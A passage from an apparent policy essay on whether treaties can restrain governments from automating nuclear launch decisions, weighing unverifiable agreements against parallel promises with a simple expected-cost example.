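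Others see little point in a treaty that nobody can verify. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The National Institute's complaint about American behaviour adds to this worry, because Congress, the courts and the press would hold the United States to an unverifiable treaty, while China would face no such pressure at home. Parallel promises at least do not give the false impression that anyone is verifying compliance.

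The disagreement matters most if a government's interests change. In the earlier example of two states, a government that feared for its leaders gained 1 by automating its launches. If breaking a treaty led to a loss of 2 through distrust and retaliation, the government would refrain. But it would suffer that loss only if its rivals found out. With a one in four chance of that, the expected loss would fall to 0.5, and the government would automate anyway. A treaty could therefore hold back a government that was mildly tempted and likely to get caught, but it would do little to stop one that badly wanted an automated system and could hide it.
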